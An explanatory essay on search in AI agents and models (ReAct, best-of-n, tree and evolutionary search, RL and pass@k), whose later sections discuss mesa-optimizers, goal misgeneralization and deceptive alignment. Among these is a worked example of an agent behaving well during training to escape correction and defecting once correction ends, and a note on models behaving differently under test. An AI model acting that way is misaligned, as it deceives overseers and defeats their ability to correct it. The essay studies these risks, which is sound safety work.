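In the basic loop, the model reads the situation, writes a thought, chooses an action and reads the result, then starts again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this loop. In one of the paper's tests, a model answered questions using Wikipedia. It could search for a page, look up a phrase on that page or submit an answer. If a search returned nothing useful, it could write down a better search term and try that.

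The model bases each action on its context, the record of everything it has observed, thought and done. A thought only adds text to this record, but an action can change the world. The agent is therefore a feedback controller with a single trajectory, like the missile, and it may not be able to undo actions such as deleting a file or sending an email. Unlike the heater, it has no formula for the error, so the model has to work out from the text what has gone wrong.

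A model that only reasoned was 56.3% accurate at checking factual claims, and access to Wikipedia raised this to 60.9%. On questions that required combining several articles, accuracy fell from 29.4% to 27.4%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures on these questions. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none with it. However, 47% of the failures with Wikipedia were reasoning errors. In one common type, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions; like the robot in its dead end, it had feedback but no better option to try.

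*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the method's higher scores. In a text game about household tasks, success depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the new task, rather than on alternating thoughts with actions. The method is still a feedback loop, whatever the reason for its scores.

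Coding agents extend the loop with more precise measurements. SWE-agent, for example, fixes reported bugs in real software by editing files and running commands in a container, an isolated environment. A failed test shows that the program is still wrong, and an error message often shows where.

Such feedback is valuable in long tasks. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, point out that an agent that gets 80% of its decisions right has a 0.8^T chance of making T decisions without a mistake. For ten decisions, the chance is 11%. If the agent noticed and repaired three quarters of its mistakes, each decision would end up right 95% of the time, and all ten would end up right 60% of the time.

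### Search around the model

The program can also run the model many times and choose among the results. Four methods are common.

| Method | Candidates | What scores them | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with a checker | Complete answers | Tests, a proof checker or another model | The answer with the highest score |
| Majority voting | Complete answers | The number of attempts that agree | The most common answer |
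| Tree search | Partial solutions | An estimate of how promising each one is | The best ones, to extend further |
| Evolutionary search | Programs | An evaluator that the user supplies | High-scoring programs, to modify further |

Best-of-n means sampling several outputs from a model and keeping the one that a checker scores highest. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) used it on programming problems that came with a few public tests. They had a model write more tests of the same kind and kept the program that passed the most tests.

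Majority voting works without a checker, but it needs the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many different answers, a vote over many samples will almost always be correct. If it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong.

Tree search can abandon a bad solution before the model finishes writing it. *LogicTrack* (2026), which checks reasoning with formal logic solvers, describes two versions. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial chains of reasoning, keeps the same number of the best results, and repeats until the top one is complete. Monte Carlo tree search chooses which chain to extend much as AlphaZero chooses which line of play to explore.

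AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only top-ranked correct programs go back into the population. To preserve variety, the system can divide the population into separate "islands" or keep programs that differ in features such as length.

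This meets Campbell's three conditions, and the selection is cumulative because each round starts from earlier successes. The variations are less blind than genetic mutations, since the model has learned what working code looks like. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system, built outside Google, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### What makes search possible

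All these methods need a score that reflects real success. AlphaEvolve can run thousands of trials without supervision, but only after someone has written a good evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Tests for ordinary software are easier to write, but they miss errors. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a program could pass every public test and still fail the hidden ones.

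Tree search also has to return to an earlier state and try something else. This is easy with written reasoning, because the program can copy the text up to that point, but much harder with a container. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if an agent can't save its state at any moment and restore it later. Software for saving containers exists, but programs running in the background may not work properly after a restore. Repeating the earlier actions in a new container takes a long time and may produce a different state, because the results can depend on timing.

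Two simpler kinds of search are still possible. In one-step lookahead, the model proposes several actions, a second model (the critic) predicts how likely each is to lead to success, and the agent carries out only the one rated highest. In trajectory selection, the agent makes several complete attempts, each in a new container, and the critic chooses one of the results. In Wentworth's terms, the agent searches the map when it uses lookahead and tries its candidates in the territory when it uses trajectory selection.

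Zainullina and colleagues trained critics on 80,000 earlier attempts with known results and tested both methods on 50 software problems. A single attempt succeeded 22.8% of the time. Lookahead raised this to 32.4%, choosing among ten attempts raised it to 37.6%, and combining the two raised it to 44.1%.

Trajectory selection requires a fresh start for every attempt. A container provides this, but an agent that negotiates with a customer or changes a company's live database doesn't get a fresh start. It can still compare proposed actions before taking one, but the quality of its choice depends on how accurately the critic predicts their results.

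### Twenty-nine candidates and no certain checker

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Several rules may fit the examples, so the solver gets two guesses.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. Three commercial models generate them by working from text, from slightly distorted images or by writing code. One of these models then reads all the candidates and their reasoning in three separate runs, each time picking the two most likely answers. The two answers with the most support become the system's guesses.

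The system solved 72.9% of the puzzles in the official test, at $38.99 per puzzle. The next entry on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90, so the extra 20 percentage points cost about 20 times as much. Repeated failures in connecting to the models probably added to the expense. A similar run on public puzzles cost about half as much.

Land analysed this public run. Of 167 test grids, 144 had at least one correct candidate. The judges failed to choose a correct candidate in 17 of these, but they solved seven more grids than majority voting would have. In one of these seven, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges included the correct answer because they noticed that the examples left open what should happen at the edge of the grid. On another grid, they combined parts of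 several wrong candidates into a correct answer.

Land acknowledges that by the time the results came out in February 2026, newer single models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the price. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Land's system scored 94.5%, but a single model has since scored 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Land expected this, and thought the same method would still improve the results of stronger models, though by less.

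### Alternatives in one stream of text

A single model can also try out alternatives before it answers. Reasoning models first write a long passage in which they may propose an approach, find a fault and switch to another. The model writes this passage as a single trajectory, one word at a time, but the text may describe several candidates, and the model can drop one without affecting anything outside the text. A reasoning model can therefore carry out selection within one continuous process, without a program that stores the candidates or ensures that the model compares them.

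Researchers have also deliberately trained models to write this way. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists several projects that turned the steps of a search program, including its dead ends, into training text. It also cites evidence that going back to an earlier step helps on some tasks but not on others.

A systematic search covers the possibilities without skipping or repeating any. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) found that reasoning models often skipped some possibilities and repeated others. One task was to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, for example with 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). One model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found a solution. Another switched between two ideas 90 times until it reached its output limit.

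Lu and colleagues show why such gaps can go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a problem takes d decisions, has m solutions, and at each decision the model keeps a needed branch in view with probability q. They calculate

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With eight solutions and q = 0.95, the chance is 98% for 20 decisions, 49% for 50 and 5% for 100. The formula assumes the solutions are independent, though in a real tree they share branches. A small improvement in q can have a large effect, since raising it to 0.99 increases the chance for 100 decisions from 5% to 98%. The failures that Lu and colleagues observed in models from early 2025 may therefore occur only on longer problems in newer models.

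More recent evidence comes from four-in-a-row, a game played on a 4-by-9 board. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 9,696 passages of reasoning from 14 models into trees of the moves each model considered. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

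The models wrote about later moves but hardly used them when choosing. Chen and colleagues predicted the choices of every model they analysed better by scoring only the position right after each candidate move than by working back from deeper positions, as a chess program does. They then deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the text about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in at most 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

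In this game, then, the models select among first moves but do little of the lookahead their text describes. That may be sensible, since a model that often loses track of the board would play badly if it relied on positions several moves ahead. The study covers one game and excludes commercial models that show only a summary of their reasoning.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

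Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training could teach a model new solutions or make it more likely to produce solutions that repeated sampling would already have found. To distinguish the two, researchers compare pass@1, the chance that one attempt is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

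Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B once in 100 tries. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 25.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from 96% to 50%.

Several studies found that real models behave somewhat like this. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) recounts that the original model often overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts, which some researchers took as evidence that training only sharpens existing ability. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) found the trained model's losses mainly on problems that the original model solved so rarely that the small groups of answers used in training seldom included a success. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) adds that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others.

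*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* also proves that, under certain conditions, every gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. But the proof assumes that training only changes how often the model uses the strategies it already has, so it can't show whether training adds new ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact words responsible for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They gave 120 problems from a mathematics competition to a small model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The original solved 10.0% on a single attempt and the trained version 19.3%. They then had the original write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next words. This replaced only about 4% of the text and raised the score to 18.4%, nine tenths of the full gain.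 Just making the original begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, though the combination has to run both models at every step. A few borrowed words were therefore enough to produce most of the gain, while the original model wrote the rest. This fits the view that training mainly steers a model toward solutions it could already write. The borrowed words may still contain something new, because using the words the original model rated most likely at the same kind of point raised the score to only 14.7%.

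The best evidence on the other side comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The original models failed all 256 attempts at each of 538 problems. After training with a curriculum adapted to the limits of what they could solve, the models solved 226 of these. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the average pass@256 slightly below that of the original models. So a decline is not inevitable, and the choice of training problems matters.

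A model that fails 256 times might still be able to find a solution. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore counts a problem as new only if the original model couldn't solve it with any number of attempts. By this standard almost nothing is new, because a language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability. But a solution that would take 10^20 attempts is out of reach in practice, like the safe without clicks, so training that makes it common adds something that sampling could not have supplied.

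### One long attempt or several short ones

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can have a model reason longer or make more attempts. Gu and colleagues compared independent attempts with a series in which the model saw its previous answers. For the same number of answers, independent attempts gave better results in both mathematics and programming. In the series, later answers tended to copy earlier ones. On one problem whose answer was 735, a model gave 147 twice in a row with nearly the same reasoning. Even with error messages, one model returned the same faulty program three times, failing the same test each time.

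The comparison did not use equal computation, because the models reasoned much less once they could see earlier answers. Studies that fix the total length of the text disagree with each other. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that refining one line of reasoning beat a vote among parallel attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points on difficult science questions, with between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each question. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), parallel attempts with 16,000 tokens were about 22% more accurate than a model that researchers kept telling to wait and think more. The second result may partly reflect a poor method of extending the reasoning, since telling a model to continue doesn't give it a new idea.

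*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured time and energy instead. It compared a single attempt with reasoning against eight attempts without reasoning on three sets of programming problems, using tests to choose among the eight. On one set, the two methods were almost equally accurate, but the eight attempts took less than half the time and energy. On another, the single attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and also faster. On the third, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and took about the same time.

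Parallel attempts do worst when each step of a task needs the result of the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple operations. With the same number of tokens, written reasoning helped a great deal, while voting among answers produced without reasoning helped only slightly. A vote can't supply the missing steps if no attempt has room for the whole calculation.

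## Whether a dangerous goal requires internal search

When an agent writes out its reasoning, people can read the alternatives it considers. It is much harder to tell whether the underlying network also searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues attributed much of the danger from trained models to this internal search, but other researchers think a model could pursue a harmful goal without it.

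### How search could make a wrong goal dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a mesa-optimizer whose objective fits the training tasks but differs from the one its developers intended. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so searching for doors and searching for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that searches for red things will find good routes to those objects instead of the doors.

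Search also lets a system find methods that training never rewarded, because it can evaluate a new plan on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people can decide not to have children, and they can build computers, which nothing in their evolutionary past prepared them to do.

The paper also gives a reason to expect search in varied environments. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, in Yudkowsky's sense, and the environment has N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on a model that can do x bits of optimization by itself, and divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets a total of

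(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice with 10 situations is x = 5, which raises the total only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to put all of P into the model's own ability, which raises the total from 10 bits to 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption is that the situations have nothing in common, but the shower rule handles every starting temperature with one multiplication. Also, x counts any optimization the trained model does on the spot, which could be a calculation rather than a comparison of plans.

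The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. For example, training might reward an agent on a small grid for reaching corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B. The agent makes five runs, and training can change it only after the first two. If it goes to B during training, training replaces its objective with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three runs.

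This strategy makes sense only if the agent's objective covers future runs, the agent knows what training rewards, and it expects the threat of being changed to end. An agent that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

| Step in the argument | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Doing well in training but pursuing something else later | Behaviour that fits both goals during training |
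| Finding a harmful means that training never rewarded | A world model, and a search or calculation that uses it |
| Giving up a gain now for a larger one later | An aim that lasts beyond the current run |
| Knowing that bad behaviour leads to correction | A world model that includes training |
| Behaving well until correction stops | That aim and that world model, and a way to get from them to an action |

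Search is one way to get from a world model to an action, but a simple rule can sometimes do the same. If D runs remain after training, going to B at once gives one visit and waiting gives D visits, so the agent should wait whenever D is more than 1. A model with this rule would only have to check one number, as a thermostat does.

It is harder to explain how a stored rule for switching from A to B could get into the model. Training rewards going to A in the first two runs, and a model that kept going to A afterwards would earn exactly the same reward. The agent's objective explains the later switch if the agent plans for B, but not if it follows a stored rule.

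### Steering without search

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski raises an objection to his own view by asking why a network would memorize effective strategies for a goal it was not trained on. He answers that a realistic mesa-controller would have to compress its strategies rather than memorize a list of them, and a simple strategy that works on the training examples can generalize wrongly to other cases.

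A model could also store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two by calculation, like the missile Demski imagined. Training could then raise the model's score by improving its knowledge, including its knowledge of training, without correcting its goal. Demski thinks this provides a critical ingredient of deception even if the model never compares plans.

He also doubts that anyone can say exactly where search ends. Methods range from trying every possible strategy to looking up the answer in a table, with searches guided by rules of thumb, Newton's method, direct solutions by calculus, and decision trees in between. Demski argues that a mesa-controller as effective as a model that searches is just as concerning, because the consequences are the same. It would also escape a detector built to find search, since it neither lists options nor uses computation to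 evaluate them.

Richard Ngo pointed out that Demski's definition of a mesa-controller covered any highly competent policy. Demski therefore wanted to exclude completely short-sighted models, such as one that answers each question well but doesn't steer events in any direction. He had not decided how to define such models. His argument shows that an effective controller isn't safe just because it does no search. It gives less reason to think that training will produce a powerful controller with the wrong goal.

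### Keys, coins and shields

Matthew Barnett gave a simpler example in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). A small network moves through a maze of keys and chests. Training rewards it for opening chests, and each chest requires a key, so going to the nearest key is a good rule. The network can follow a wall until it sees a key and then move toward the key. It may keep collecting keys when it should be opening chests, without ever comparing plans.

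In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett described a lunar lander that learns a few fixed rules for firing its thrusters based on whether red ground is to its left, to its right or directly below. If every landing pad in training was red, the lander may later steer skilfully into a red crater. Barnett thought that agents built from such rules could become highly competent if the rules called on complicated subroutines, such as ones that prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris.

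A reader objected that finding a route involves search. Barnett answered that the fault would still lie in the rules that decide when to use the route-finding subroutine. This answer supports his claim about where the fault is, but in giving it he concedes that the agent's competence may come from search.

Rohin Shah agreed with Barnett that the 2019 definition was too narrow. He thought most readers of Hubinger's paper worried about models with an explicit search, world model and objective. He wanted them to worry about any model that could reasonably be described as pursuing the wrong goal, however it works inside.

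Researchers soon produced such failures in experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple video games in which two goals led to much the same behaviour. They then changed the games so that the two goals required different behaviour. The networks were feedforward, so they kept no memory from one step to the next.

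| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Reach some cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
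| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training may not correct an agent that values keys for their own sake. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent collects keys a little too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use.

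When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the coin game's training levels, the agents missed it far less often. Agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level had not learned to ignore coins completely, because they still missed them less often than an agent that could not see coins would have.

Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). By their definition, the model must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, or learn it quickly, but behave as if it had another goal, whether or not it represents that goal internally.

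In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm, losing less reward than it had when its skills still worked.

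Another agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, so it learned to favour shields. In 200-step games it often destroyed all the monsters, but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

A third agent, which never stopped learning, got better at chopping down trees until most copies of its environment had none left. It learned to chop sustainably only after a long period of almost no reward. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees never grew back. So correction can come too late even if the agent hides nothing.

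Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, failed in a similar way. Its prompt contained ten arithmetic examples, and in each one the model had to ask for two unknown values. When it then had to add 6 and 2, it first asked, "What's 6?"

These experiments are good evidence that a model can competently pursue an unintended goal even when training rewards the right behaviour. They are weaker evidence about search, because neither definition depends on how the model works inside, and even a feedforward network may look ahead, as Leela's chess network does. Search also matters most to Hubinger and colleagues' argument when a model invents new ways to cause harm, whereas these agents misused skills that training had rewarded, such as running to the right or following a partner.

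### What the smallest circuit might do

Search takes computation, so one might try to prevent it by limiting computation. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Such a circuit would have no gates to spare for examining bad options.

A circuit can reproduce a searching agent's policy even if nothing in it looks like a search. Suppose a task has 40-bit inputs and an agent finds each answer with a million-step search. A table of all the answers would have about a trillion rows, but a circuit can reproduce T steps of computation with roughly T × log₂ T gates, which is about 20 million here, up to a constant factor. The smallest circuit that gives the same answers is no larger than this. It may carry out the search in another form or reach the answers by a shortcut.

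Researchers disagreed about whether a circuit that simulates a searching agent is itself searching, but the answer matters little for safety. If the agent would behave well until correction stopped and then cause harm, a circuit with the same policy would too. Finding no search in a model is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

The argument applies only if the circuit copies the agent on every input. A circuit that matches the agent only on the training tasks could behave harmlessly on other inputs. Gradient descent also doesn't minimize circuit size, so the argument shows that a dangerous policy without visible search is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one.

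### Replies in favour of search

Hubinger accepted that simple agents like the lander could fail as Barnett described. He still thought capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would require optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". The lander's rules can guide it to red ground on either side, but they would not help it if someone blocked its path or tried to switch it off.

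*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* contains a related argument against Demski's own view. If a model has no explicit goal, one harmful habit gives little reason to expect another that serves the same end. Several habits are more likely to work together if they all come from one represented goal. But such a goal could guide a calculation as well as a search, so Demski suggested that representing a goal might matter more than searching.

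A commenter on Barnett's first essay compared three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol never plans to escape but would walk out through an open door. Bob spends 23 hours a day reading and socializing, much as Carol does, and one hour working on his escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, all five will fail at once only one time in 100,000, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. Bob will look for a way to make them all fail at once, so he is nearly as dangerous as Alice.

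The comparison shows why a little planning can matter more than many bad habits. It also weakens Barnett's point that people rarely compare more than a few options, since Bob needs to do so only occasionally. But it doesn't show whether planning requires search in the strict sense, because the recurrent networks that settled on a whole plan at once could respond to new rewards without comparing finished plans.

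### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith offers a middle position. A model with clean goal-directedness has one part that represents its goal and another that works out how to achieve goals in general. In principle, someone could replace the goal without changing the rest. In a model with messy goal-directedness, goals, beliefs and skills are mixed together in many heuristics and impulses that particular situations activate.

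People seem to rely partly on internal search and partly on heuristics. They can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie from a jar without deciding to. Heuristics can be better than explicit reasoning in familiar conditions. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts might fail in another market. Messy goals don't guarantee safety, since people's goals are messy and people can still seek power and do great harm.

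Carlsmith thinks scheming may require a cleaner goal than ordinary good behaviour does. A helpful assistant can rely on learned habits for much of its work, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power later, and it must be ready to stop when that calculation changes. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, adapts to its opponents well enough to seem somewhat goal-directed, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for power.

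Messiness could also make pretending harder. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. A worker of equal ability who enjoys the job would probably do it better, because the advocate's compassion affects how he handles the animals. If models' skills and values are mixed in this way, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals may score lower in training. This effect may be small, since many people, such as spies, work well for causes they dislike.

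In 2026, some language-model agents acted harmfully, both in tests and in real use. Their behavior shows that an agent can also pursue an unauthorized aim through reasoning it writes out, whatever its network does internally.

### Looking for an objective or testing behaviour

If dangerous goals require search, inspectors have something definite to look for. Hubinger hoped models that search could be easier to divide into parts, letting people find and check the objective before using the model. He thought this would still work for an agent like the lander, whose objective depends on a few fixed conditions. He was more worried about a model whose objective and search keep changing each other, as he thinks happens in people.

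*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) shows why it would help to separate the parts of a planner. Suppose one learned model predicts events and another scores them. Better predictions should make the planner more competent, but may also make it more harmful if the scores are wrong. A developer who sees only the planner's failures might improve its predictions when the fault is in its scores.

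In the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Shah warned that a tool for finding objectives in a network's weights could miss other dangerous systems, including one like Bob. Even a network that plans may have no complete objective to find. The Sokoban network, for example, has no separate, general formula for scoring plans.

Behavioural tests can detect a wrong goal even if nobody knows how the model represents it. They work best when they separate things that always occurred together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level, but testers have to know what to separate. To illustrate the difficulty, Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training reaches objectives with shorter descriptions more easily. About 1,000 possible objectives are shorter than an intended objective that takes 10 bits to describe, and about a billion are shorter than one that takes 30 bits.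 Training must include a situation where each shorter objective conflicts with the intended one to rule it out, though one situation may rule out many.

Testing also relies on the model not behaving differently because it is being tested. The agent with the hidden objective would go to corner A whenever it thought training could still change it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same contrast between a goal that a model merely learned wrongly and a learned optimizer that has its own objective and may conceal itself.

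Inspecting a network's internals is therefore most useful where behavioural tests are weakest, and vice versa. If a model has a clean objective, that objective may be easier to find inside the network, but the model may also be better at passing tests strategically. A messy model may be less able to keep up a pretence, but it may have no single objective to find, and its behaviour in one situation is a poorer guide to its behaviour in another. Demski wrote in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that nobody knows how to rule out misaligned mesa-optimizers. Developers who can't tell which kind of model they have would need to use both methods, and to include tests that the model can't easily distinguish from real use.
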